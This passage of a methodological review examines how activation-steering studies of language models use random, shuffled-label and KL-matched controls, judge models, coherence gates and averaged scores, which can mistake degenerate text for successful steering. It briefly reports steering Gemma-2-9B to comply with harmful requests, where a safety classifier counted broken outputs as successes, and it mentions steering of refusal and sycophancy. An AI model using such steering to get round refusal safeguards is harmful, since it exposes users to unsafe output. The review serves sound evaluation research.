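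Vitenko also asked a judge model whether it would accept individual solutions as worked examples for a student. It accepted 85.0 per cent of unsteered solutions and 83.5 per cent of steered ones. He used only problems that the model had solved both with and without steering, which excluded the answers most likely to be broken. On competition problems, the same steering cut accuracy by 7 points, and 37 per cent of the outputs switched into Chinese. The evidence that steering leaves the text intact is therefore strongest on the easier problems.

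Reversing the vector worked as a control only at low strength, because at full strength extra doubt is hard to tell apart from runaway text. At a relative strength of 0.25, the reversed vector nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer, without a clear change in accuracy. At full strength, outputs were more than three times as long as normal, 55 per cent of them reached the token limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

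### Equal length, unequal damage

Jung and colleagues also piloted a second model, Gemma-4-31B-it, with 30 stories per condition. At strengths 16 and 32, every story steered with the chosen vector was degenerate and had no events, whether the vector steered towards or away from social events. The random vector of equal length produced no degenerate stories.

At strength 16, steering away from social events lowered the score by 23.67 points, but only because broken stories count as zero. Steering towards social events lowered it by exactly the same amount, which revealed the problem. The random vector left the stories readable, so a researcher who had run only the "away" direction and the random control would have seen what looked like strong evidence for the chosen direction.

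A random edit that leaves the text intact cannot rule out that the chosen vector changes the score by making the text incoherent, because such an edit only shows how the score responds when the text stays coherent.

The way Jung and colleagues built the vector may explain the difference in damage. They divided each classifier weight by the spread of the activations in that coordinate, which emphasises coordinates that vary little. Gemma's activations had a standard deviation of 0.045 along the resulting direction, compared with 1.69 in OLMo. At strength 16, the vector added to Gemma's activations was only 0.72 long, but that was 16 standard deviations along the chosen direction. The same length may have been well within the normal range along a random direction, but this is a guess because they do not report the spread there.

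Random edits are often this harmless, possibly because later layers correct them, so a steering method can easily show a larger effect than a random control. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes refusal by rotating activations within a plane, but when two random directions defined the plane, rotation had little or no effect on five of the six models. One researcher who searched for vectors with unusual effects had the informal impression that random vectors of the same length usually just rephrased the unsteered answer, if they changed it at all.

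### Owls, dolphins and a rule for broken output

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used several controls in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a study of how a preference passes from one model to another. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had them write number sequences, and trained fresh copies on the numbers alone, for ten generations. They then steered the original model with several vectors, asked it to choose an animal, and counted how many of its replies mentioned owls.

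One vector was the average difference in activations between the owl-trained models and the original. At a relative strength of 0.93 in layer 26, it made the model mention owls in 98.3 per cent of replies. A random vector of equal length never exceeded 3.7 per cent at any layer. A decoy vector, which the researchers made by subtracting one dolphin vector from another built with different prompts, never exceeded 1.3 per cent. Neither adding a vector of that length nor subtracting concept vectors was enough to produce such a high rate of owl mentions.

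Beating these controls did not guarantee readable text. Another vector, the difference between owl prompts and neutral prompts, made the model mention owls in 65.7 per cent of replies at a relative strength of 0.70. But when a judge model graded replies that mentioned owls, it rated 96.6 per cent of them as degraded. At a strength of 0.93, the owl rate fell to 13.7 per cent because many replies were too broken to match the keyword.

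Vo and colleagues had a rule for discarding strengths that broke the output. They dropped a strength if either of these held:

- the average reply was less than half as long as without steering
- the average share of letters among the characters fell by more than 0.15.

At a relative strength of 1.39, this rule excluded the vectors derived from the tenth generation of owl-preferring models but not a control vector of the same length, so vectors of equal length again did different amounts of damage. The control came from a model that had the same training on numbers but never had an owl-preferring teacher.

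The rule catches near-empty replies and strings of symbols, but it is lenient. At 0.93, the vector from owl and neutral prompts cut average reply length to about 55 per cent of normal, just above the minimum. A normal-length reply consisting only of the word "owl" repeated would pass both tests.

A separate check for broken output gave very different rates for three vectors of equal length at layer 24:

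| Vector | Outputs flagged as broken |
|---|---|
| Dolphin minus dolphin (the decoy) | 16.2% |
| Owl minus dolphin | 17.0% |
| Owl minus neutral | 80.2% |

The decoy happened to do about as much damage as the owl-minus-dolphin vector. In neighbouring layers, the owl-minus-dolphin vector could make nearly every reply mention an owl, while the decoy almost never produced a mention. This is better evidence that breakdown did not cause the owl mentions than a comparison with a harmless random vector would be. The decoy is not a matched control for the owl-minus-neutral vector, which broke five times as many outputs.

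### Matching on damage instead of length

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, avoid relying on luck by adjusting the strength of every control. They measure how far an edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then tune each vector until it causes about the same shift. For a small edit of length c along a direction v of length one,

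KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the probabilities are to the activation. Matching on length fixes c but not vᵀFv. If vᵀFv were 25 times as large for the steering vector as for a random one, the random vector would have to be five times as long to shift the probabilities equally.

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each of three kinds. Their score compares the logits of two possible answers, and the steering vector raised it by 4.23.

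| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls that beat the steering vector | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

When the random vectors caused as large a shift on neutral prompts as the steering vector did, one in twenty had more than half of the steering vector's effect. The steering vector still had a larger effect than any of them, but the margin was much smaller than a comparison with harmless random edits would suggest.

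The steering direction failed the test against shuffled labels, with a corrected p-value of 0.0156, above the limit of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. Many of the shuffled vectors pointed almost the same way as the original, so this failure does not mean the direction was arbitrary. If every pair of contrasting texts gave exactly the same difference, flipping some of the signs would shorten or reverse the average but keep it on the same line, unless it cancelled completely. After rescaling, the shuffled vector would be either the original or its reverse.

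Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is only partial. Luo and colleagues show that the overlap depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction, and that adding more pairs does not remove it. All four shuffled vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines alongside the test. The reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90, about as much as the original vector raised it.

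Raj also used random, shuffled-label and KL-matched controls on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the steering vectors clearly outperformed all three. But matching KL does not ensure equal coherence, because harmless rephrasing also shifts the probabilities. Luo and colleagues measured only 16 tokens, too few to detect a loop that starts later.

Researchers could test whether loss of coherence explains a behavioural change by strengthening each random vector until it causes as much incoherence as the steering vector. If the steering vector makes 20 per cent of outputs incoherent, each random vector would also have to make 20 per cent incoherent, on the same prompts and by the same measure. If the behavioural score then falls by 30 points under the steering vector and by 28 under the random vectors, loss of coherence could explain most of the fall. If the random vectors leave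 the score unchanged, that amount of incoherence is not enough to explain the fall.

The random vector also has to cause the same kind of damage as the steering vector. A program that searches for refusal phrases might score empty replies differently from replies that repeat "I cannot", even if both sets contain the same share of broken text. Some random vectors may not produce the same mixture of loops and near-empty replies at any strength. Jung and colleagues, Vitenko, and Vo and colleagues all matched their random vectors to the steering vector by length, so none of their studies includes this test.

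### How many random directions are enough

Random vectors of the same magnitude can have quite different effects. On 997 easy maths problems, one of Vitenko's three random vectors left the average output length unchanged, while another increased it by 18.9 per cent. A study that used only one of them could have reported either result as the effect of a random edit.

Averages over many settings vary less from one random draw to another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors for each combination of model and contrast. One of its main results, a standardised effect of 4.94, ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the draw. Averaging over models and contrasts probably hides larger variation within each combination.

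The number of random directions also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the chosen vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring highest among itself and B controls. That chance is 50 per cent with one control, 5 per cent with 19 and about 0.3 per cent with 320, however many stories the model writes. Luo and colleagues started with 100 controls of each kind, but needed more because no result with 100 could meet their significance threshold after correction for three tests.

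A chosen direction can have a vastly larger effect than random ones simply because the activation space has many dimensions, so a random vector has very little of its length along any one line. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removes a direction from the activations and measures how much worse they separate texts about a concept from other texts. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation by 66.3 per cent on average, and the median ratio of this effect to that of removing random directions was about 2,552. The paper warns against treating this ratio as a calibrated effect size.

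Researchers could steer with each random direction at several strengths and plot the change in the behavioural score against the share of incoherent outputs. With enough random directions, they would not need to match coherence loss exactly. If the chosen vector has a targeted effect, its change in score should fall outside the range for random directions at the same level of coherence loss.

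## Judged scores and the rules that combine them

To plot a behavioural score against the share of incoherent outputs, researchers must first identify the incoherent ones. Surface measures miss fluent nonsense, so many studies use a judge model. The judge usually scores the behaviour as well, and the researchers then choose a rule for combining the scores. Either the judge's instructions or the combining rule can cause incoherent text to be counted as successful steering.

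### What the judge's instructions leave out

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring scheme from AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways of making a model bring up a given concept (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores each output 0, 1 or 2 under each of three separate prompts.

| Score | What earns a 2 | What the judge has to disregard |
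|---|---|---|
| Concept | The text clearly includes the concept | Grammar, logical coherence, fluency |
| Instruction | The text clearly relates to the instruction's topic | Grammar, coherence, informativeness |
| Fluency | The language is almost perfect | Completeness, relevance, coherence with the wider context, informativeness |

Under these prompts, text that keeps repeating itself about carrots should score 2 for the concept "carrot" and 0 for fluency, since the fluency prompt gives repetitive text as an example of a 0. If the instruction was to name a vegetable, the text could also score 2 for instruction.

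If the concept judge also marked down bad grammar, a lower concept score could mean either less of the concept or worse text, so it makes sense to score concept and fluency separately. But a concept score that ignores grammar can't show that steering worked without a fluency score for the same output.

Yang and colleagues' own results show how little the concept score changes when steering makes text less fluent. They steered Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with difference-of-averages vectors, first on English prompts and then on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The vectors raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both cases, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the other languages.

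None of the three prompts covers coherence across sentences. A reply made of well-formed sentences that contradict one another could score 2 on all three if it mentions the concept and stays on topic.

### A classifier that rewarded broken text

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* warns that automated safety classifiers may count degenerate text as successful steering. Its method, HiDRA, maps activations into a higher-dimensional space, adds the steering vector there and maps the result back. In one test, the researchers used HiDRA to try to make Gemma-2-9B comply with 100 harmful requests, and measured success with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that flags unsafe text.

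The mapping applies a simple function to every coordinate. The default function leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed slope. The researchers varied the slope, tried other functions, and read some of the outputs.

| Function | Counted as successes | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Default, slope 0.01 or 0.02 | 0% | Empty |
| Default, slope 0.1 to 0.3 | 76–91% | Degenerate |
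| Default, slope 0.5 to 0.9 | 87–89% | Much less broken |
| x³ | 95% | Degenerate |
| x + x³ | 99% | Degenerate |

A search for the highest success rate would have chosen x + x³, one of the settings that broke the text. Among the broken outputs, the classifier scored empty ones as complete failures and repetitive ones mostly as successes. A keyword classifier in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* labelled degenerate outputs as refusals, so a different classifier on the same kind of task could have scored the broken settings as failures.

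Llama Guard may have been right about some of these outputs. Under the last two functions, the repetition often came near the end of the response, so the model may have complied before the text broke down. The success rate doesn't show how often that happened.

### How far judges agree

AxBench tested its judge against five people, each of whom rated 30 steered outputs from Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues report that the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, and that the human raters' correlation with one another was 0.57. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the judge, since it agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves.

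A correlation of 0.58 between two sets of ratings is reasonable for comparing averages over thousands of outputs, where random errors mostly cancel. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular output is broken, because one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Macocco and colleagues found closer agreement on fluency, but with a different judge and different texts.

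Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without using human ratings. They ran 2,304 steering experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, covering nine concepts such as London, anger and weddings. In each experiment, the model continued the words "I think" for 30 tokens. Each judge then rated the text from 1 to 10 for both concept and coherence in a single reply. AxBench's separate prompts seem safer, because when a judge gives both ratings at once, one may influence the other.

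The analysis of agreement covered 72 conditions, one for each combination of concept, model, way of computing the vector and way of applying it. It did not cover all 2,304 runs.

| Measure of agreement | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, original scores | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, after rescaling each judge's scores | 0.85 |

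Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was low for the original scores because Gemini gave much higher scores, averaging 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. Agreement was high once the judges' scores were rescaled to have the same mean and spread.

Jafari and colleagues describe the intraclass correlation as a measure of absolute agreement, but their figure comes from the version that is unaffected by a constant gap between judges. That version is (F − 1)/(F + 1), where F is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the residual variation. Their reported F of 8.02 gives 0.78. The low alpha is therefore the only one of the four values that reflects the difference in generosity between the judges.

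This difference hardly affects how methods rank. Jafari and colleagues compared adding a vector with rotating the activation towards it, for two models and two ways of computing the vector. Rotation scored higher with both judges in three of the four comparisons, and the two methods scored almost the same in the fourth. But the difference matters a great deal for any rule with a fixed threshold, because more outputs pass under the judge that gives higher scores.

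The results also provide little information about coherence on its own. Jafari and colleagues multiply the two ratings, and the means of 0.40 and 0.22 match the averages of these products, so the agreement figures apparently measure agreement on the product. Two judges could agree perfectly on a product of 0.27 even if one rated an output 0.9 for the concept and 0.3 for coherence, while the other rated it 0.3 for the concept and 0.9 for coherence.

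Both judges' coherence ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the strongest attention weight just after the edited layer. This is some evidence that the ratings measure something real, because the attention weight does not depend on any judge's opinion. However, strong edits could lower both numbers without one causing the other.

### Coherence gates

A coherence gate is a rule that drops an output, or scores it zero, when its coherence is below a threshold. With b for the behavioural score, c for coherence and t for the threshold, the zero-scoring version is

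gated score = b if c ≥ t, otherwise 0

Cao and colleagues used such a gate in their sweep of Qwen3.5-27B, counting a harmful output only if it scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, built a gate without a judge model, using a minimum length and the unique-token ratio, which is the type-token ratio computed on tokens instead of words. The experiment used messages in which someone shares something they made and wants recognition, not criticism. Qwen2.5-3B respected this wish in 65 per cent of 60 replies and offered unwanted feedback in the rest. Steering raised the share that respected it to 82 per cent at relative strength 0.5 and 98 per cent at 1.

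The gate matters because a word list determines whether a reply counts as offering feedback. Nonsense seldom does, so without a gate the model could reach 100 per cent by producing nonsense. The text lost coherence at a relative strength of 1.5, and Kwon excluded that setting.

One of Kwon's controls shows how much a loss of coherence could change a score. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction that favours the opening words of an acknowledgement over those of an offer of feedback. Only 2 of 24 replies were coherent. Steering one way along this direction produced 16 more replies with feedback than steering the other way, compared with a difference of 14 for the real steering vector. The difference of 16 was opposite to the expected direction, but someone who saw only the score would have taken it for a strong reverse effect.

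Kwon's gate has the weaknesses of the measures it combines. The paper states neither threshold, so a reader can't tell how strict the gate was. Three people rated 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and by majority vote the share without unwanted feedback rose from 71 to 100 per cent. But they too judged only whether a reply offered unwanted feedback, so their ratings confirm the word list but not the gate.

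The threshold can decide the result of a study. In this invented example, a strong edit produces 100 outputs of varying quality:

| Judged coherence | Outputs | Outputs that show the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 4 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 |

Without a gate, 42 per cent of the outputs show the behaviour. The gated score is 24 per cent with a threshold of 50 and 4 per cent with a threshold of 70. A stricter judge has the same effect as a higher threshold. If the judge rated every output 15 points lower, the middle group would fail a threshold of 50, and the score would again be 4 per cent.

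Dropping the failed outputs instead of scoring them zero gives 30 per cent at a threshold of 50 and 10 per cent at 70. It also introduces its own bias, because the remaining outputs are not a random sample. A study should at least report its result at several thresholds. In this example, that would show that the behaviour appears mostly in text of doubtful quality.

### Harmonic means

AxBench combines its three scores with a harmonic mean. For concept score C, instruction score I and fluency score F, the overall score of an output is

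O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and O is 0 if any of the three is 0. An output that scores 2 on everything gets 2. If one score drops to 1, O falls to 1.5, and if all three are 1, O is 1. The rule therefore contains a gate that rejects outputs with a fluency of 0, but it is lenient above that. Text with noticeable errors scores 1 for fluency and can still earn three-quarters of the maximum.

The order of the calculation affects the result. In the next example, half the outputs mention the concept but are incoherent, and the other half are fluent but don't mention it.

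| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the outputs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other half | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average scores | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each output's scores and then averages the results, which gives 0. Taking the harmonic mean of the average scores instead gives 3/(1 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.2, although no output succeeded. This method never gives a lower figure than AxBench's, so any error overstates how well the steering worked. Readers make the same error if they apply the formula to a published table of average scores.

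Yang and colleagues, like AxBench, score each output first. In their results, the rule separates one pair of methods well but hides the differences between another pair. All changes are relative to the unsteered model, in points on scales from 0 to 2, on English prompts.

| Model and method | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, linear classifier's weights | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
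| 9B, HiDRA | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 2B, fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B, FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

HiDRA increased the concept score slightly more than the classifier's weights did, but its overall gain was little more than half as large, so much of the increase must have come in outputs that failed in another way. The second pair is an instruction in the prompt to mention the concept whatever the question, and FLAS, a trained network that shifts the activations in several small steps. Their overall gains are almost equal, although FLAS brought up the concept more and strayed further from the user's instruction.

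An average of harmonic means also doesn't show how the outputs differ. It is 1 both when every output scores 1 on everything and when half the outputs score 2 on everything and the other half have a fluency of 0. Publishing the number of outputs with each combination of scores would distinguish these cases. Three scores with three levels each give only 27 combinations.

### Trade-off curves and SteerScope

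A trade-off curve plots each steering strength in a sweep as a point, with the behavioural score on one axis and damage on the other. This avoids having to decide how much damage a given change in behaviour is worth. One method dominates another where it reaches a higher behavioural score with less damage. Izawa and colleagues used such curves to compare ways of steering personas, with judged coherence as the only measure of damage.

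Yang and colleagues use a much broader measure in SteerScope, their evaluation suite. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models, mostly with vectors for 500 concepts. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. They ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths.

Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one is the concept score, three describe the method (for example, how much training data it needs), and eleven measure side effects. The eleven include instruction relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each of these eleven metrics by that metric's natural range and average the results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

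The better prompting baseline used a short instruction that another language model had written for each concept. No activation steering method exceeded its concept score on either model without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, which learns an edit at every layer that imitates the effect of a prompt, came closest. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

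A-PSR made the concept more prominent than prompting did and had a higher overall score on AxBench. On English prompts with the smaller model, its overall gain was 0.95, against 0.84 for prompting. But it lost 0.48 points of instruction relevance, more than four times the 0.11 that prompting lost. Which method ranks first therefore depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

On those same prompts, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered fluency by only 0.01 points. This model can evidently express the concepts in well-formed text, so if a steering method loses much more fluency at a similar concept score, expressing the concept does not require that extra loss.

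SteerScope also has a control called "Random", a vector computed from shuffled labels. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 0.001 points on the smaller model and 0.034 on the larger. The difference of averages computed with the real labels raised it by 0.31 and 0.46, so the labels clearly mattered.

But the control left the text almost intact, with fluency losses of 0.004 and 0.026, so it can't show how breakdown affects the concept score. The set-up made such small losses likely. Yang and colleagues do not mention rescaling the shuffled vector, and they chose the strength for each method that gave the best overall score. With a useless vector, this favours strengths that have little effect on the text.

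A trade-off curve built from averages also loses track of which scores belong to the same output, which AxBench's rule preserves. SteerScope cannot recover this information, because most of its side-effect metrics come from different prompts than the concept score.

### What the weights can and cannot change

Yang and colleagues weighted the eleven metrics equally and tested how much their results depended on that choice. They drew a million random sets of weights, recalculated the composite for each, and checked whether any other method at any strength had both a higher concept score and smaller side effects than prompting.

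| How they drew the weights | Prompting undominated, 2B | Prompting undominated, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| All combinations equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The ranking hardly depends on the weights, unless someone cares about only a few of the metrics. But the test keeps the same eleven metrics and scoring method, and some of those metrics give odd results when a model breaks down.

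The figures below are invented to show the problem in an extreme case, in which a strong edit has left a model writing nonsense and guessing at multiple-choice questions.

| Metric | Before | After | Loss as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction relevance (0–2) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fluency (0–2) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Precise instructions | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
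| Knowledge, four options | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Language understanding | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Truthfulness, two options | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Social bias, first score | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Social bias, second score | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Unsafe replies | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |

The losses add up to 3.60, which gives a composite of 0.33 for a model that no longer works. On this invented scale, A-PSR's 0.12, or twelve percentage points, is more than a third of the way to total collapse. Guessing limits how far the multiple-choice scores can fall. The last four metrics improve because random answers show no consistent bias and nonsense is neither unsafe nor a refusal. Even the direction of these changes is uncertain, since Llama Guard classified most of HiDRA's repetitive outputs as unsafe.

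Five of the eleven metrics are also computed from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not from text it writes. Izawa and colleagues found that such scores can stay level while replies become incoherent. If an edit reduced relevance and fluency to zero and left the other nine metrics unchanged, the composite would be only 2/11, or about 0.18.

Yang and colleagues found a sign of this problem when they ranked the methods separately on each metric. Refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with most of the other metrics, so methods that did badly on those did not tend to do badly on it. This pattern could appear because steering made the model more willing to help or because it left the model unable to write a refusal. Reading the replies to the harmless requests would distinguish the two explanations, but the average refusal rate cannot.

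## How equal averages can hide different behaviour

An average behavioural score mixes coherent and degenerate outputs. If d is the share of outputs that are degenerate, then

average = (1 − d) × (average of coherent outputs) + d × (average of degenerate outputs)

Many combinations of these quantities give the same average, so two runs with equal scores can differ both in how much of the text broke down and in how the model behaved in the rest.

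### Two ways to score 0.40

In an invented example, a model plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in each of two steered runs. A cooperative reply scores 1, and any other reply, including a broken one, scores 0.

| | Broken replies | Coherent replies | Cooperative replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 100 | 40 | 1.00 × 0.40 + 0 × 0 = 0.40 |
| Run B | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40 |

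If the unsteered model also cooperates in 40 rounds, steering appears from the average to have done nothing in either run. But in run B it made 60 replies unreadable, and the other 40 all cooperate. Steering may have made the model fully cooperative, or it may have made unreadable only the 60 replies that would have defected and left the other 40 unchanged.

A reader who knows d and the score of the broken outputs can solve the equation for the coherent average. In run B, that gives 0.40/0.40, or 1.00. But the result is sensitive to errors in d. If a detector found only 50 of the 60 broken replies, the estimate would fall to 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

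An average can also hide changes when all the text is coherent. Suppose steering flips 20 of 100 answers, ten from cooperation to defection and ten from defection to cooperation. The average stays at 0.40. To detect these changes, a researcher has to compare the steered and unsteered replies to each prompt and count the flips in each direction.

Under greedy decoding, the edit causes all 20 flips. With sampling, some answers change by chance, so the researcher also needs to count the flips between two unsteered runs.

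### Head edits that changed answers but not the rate

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, compared answers one by one while testing a published method for reducing social bias. The method looks for attention heads that contribute more to biased replies than to fair ones, and switches them off. Alam set the output of ten selected heads to zero at every position while the model generated text. This edit removes components instead of adding a steering vector, but like steering, it can make text incoherent and distort a score.

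The experiment used 4-bit versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding. Each model played a persona and had to say which of two social groups had more of some trait, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Based on the first 250 characters of each reply, a program labelled it "unfair" if the model chose a group, "fair" if the model declined or hedged, and "unclassifiable" otherwise. The unfairness rate is the share of unfair replies among those labelled fair or unfair.

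In one experiment, Qwen answered 100 questions under six conditions:

| Heads set to zero | Unfair | Fair | Unclassifiable | Unfairness rate | Flips away from "unfair" | Degenerate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | – | 0 | 19.2 |
| Set chosen by the method | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 | 44.8 |
| Heads linked to fair replies | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 18.4 |
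| Random set 0 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 0.976 | 19 | 34 | 30.2 |
| Random set 1 | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Random set 2 | 94 | 1 | 5 | 0.989 | 5 | 17 | 53.6 |

The six rates are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.967). But random set 0 changed the verdict on 19 unfair replies, 14 of which were degenerate. Under this edit, 41 per cent of degenerate replies lost their "unfair" label, compared with 8 per cent of the other replies.

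Alam calls these changes flips from unfair to fair, but only two replies in that condition had the label "fair". At least 17 of the 19 must therefore have become unclassifiable. The rate hardly moved because its denominator excludes unclassifiable replies. If Alam had counted them as "not unfair", the rate would have dropped from 98 to 80 per cent, which would have looked like a reduction in bias. An earlier version of the analysis made that mistake.

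The damage was mild. All 34 degenerate replies contained a doubled word, as in "People from the the north". A program that looks for the name of a group could easily miss a name that contains a doubled word. In some of these replies, the model may have chosen a group just as before, so only the label would have changed.

Alam reports that the apparent reduction in bias under random set 0 vanished once all degenerate replies were dropped, and cites a test across the six conditions with p = 0.989. That test had already found no difference with those replies included, so it can't show that the reduction vanished. The flips are better evidence, because only five remain without the degenerate replies, and even if nothing flipped the other way, an exact test gives p = 0.06.

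The set of heads chosen by the method changed no verdicts, but mean reply length rose from 19.2 to 44.8 tokens. This change does not show up in the average or the flips. It was not specific to the chosen heads, since random set 2 lengthened replies even more. The program checks only the first 250 characters, so it would also miss any qualification that a longer reply adds after that point. On another set of questions, the program's verdict matched a human label for 91 per cent of replies within this limit and 70 per cent of longer ones.

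This experiment could hardly detect a rise in bias because only two replies were fair at the start. Alam therefore also used 80 questions on which Qwen gave 19 fair replies when unedited. Of ten random sets of heads tested on these questions, three significantly reduced the number of fair replies and two increased it. Another left only 26 replies classifiable, of which 14 (54 per cent) were unfair, compared with 76 per cent without the edit. Alam excluded that condition as broken. No set of heads chosen by the method reduced unfairness in text that was mostly intact.

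Pooling also misled Alam about what the chosen heads respond to. Across four prompt styles, the heads' score had a rank correlation of −0.76 with reply length, which suggested they tracked length. Within the individual styles, the correlations were −0.68, −0.28, −0.03 and +0.22, so most of the pooled correlation came from differences between the styles.

### Averages with and without the broken text

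Removing even many degenerate outputs may leave an average almost unchanged. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered models between the viewpoint of an individual and that of a large institution. Their vector is the average activation for roles such as a central bank governor minus the average for roles such as a worried parent. They added it at layer 18 to every generated token. A judge model rated each answer from 1 (individual concerns) to 5 (institutional concerns) and also flagged degenerate outputs.

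The table gives the results for 40 general questions about social policy, such as how to handle the mental health crisis. One Qwen output at −4 has no rating.

| Model | Strength α | Non-degenerate outputs | Average of all outputs | Average without degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4 | 23 of 40 | 3.125 | 3.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 40 of 40 | 4.525 | 4.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 | 39 of 40 | 4.900 | 4.897 |
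| Qwen3-8B | −4 | 39 of 39 | 4.821 | 4.821 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 40 of 40 | 4.900 | 4.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4 | 40 of 40 | 4.975 | 4.975 |

For Llama at −4, 17 of the 40 outputs were degenerate, but removing them lowered the average by only 0.125. The equation gives the degenerate outputs an average of (40 × 3.125 − 23 × 3.000)/17, or 3.29, which is close to the coherent outputs' average of 3.000. A small difference between the two columns therefore doesn't show that few outputs were degenerate. The coherent outputs scored even lower than the degenerate ones, which suggests that degeneration was not the main reason for the lower score.

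Qin and colleagues also ran a small sweep with five prompts per setting. It includes two pairs of settings with identical averages:

| Model and prompts | Strength α | Average score | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general questions | +12 | 5.0 | 0% |
| Llama, general questions | +12 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Llama, questions that allow a personal answer | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Llama, questions that allow a personal answer | −8 | 2.0 | 100% |

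At a strength of −8, every Llama output on the personal questions was degenerate, yet the average score was about the same as without steering. On the general questions, the two models look equally institutional at +12, but their unsteered scores were already 5.0 for Qwen and 4.8 for Llama, so neither could rise much.

The judge may apply a broad definition of degeneration. Qin and colleagues read Llama's answers to a question about housing costs and put the start of mostly repetitive or nonsensical text at about +16, so some of the outputs flagged at +12 may still have been partly readable.

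### Scores at both ends of a scale

An average score can fall near the middle of a scale even when almost none of the outputs score there. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into edits to sparse-autoencoder features. They steered two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards 14 behaviours such as being funny or professional. Each model reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, and a judge model rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

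On the 8-billion-parameter model, Auto Steer raised the average behaviour score from 2.78 to 3.34 and lowered the average coherence score from 4.57 to 2.24. Behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5 across the methods Sprejer and colleagues compared. If every reply scored either 1 or 5, an average of 3.34 would mean that 58 per cent scored 5 and the rest scored 1, showing no trace of the behaviour.

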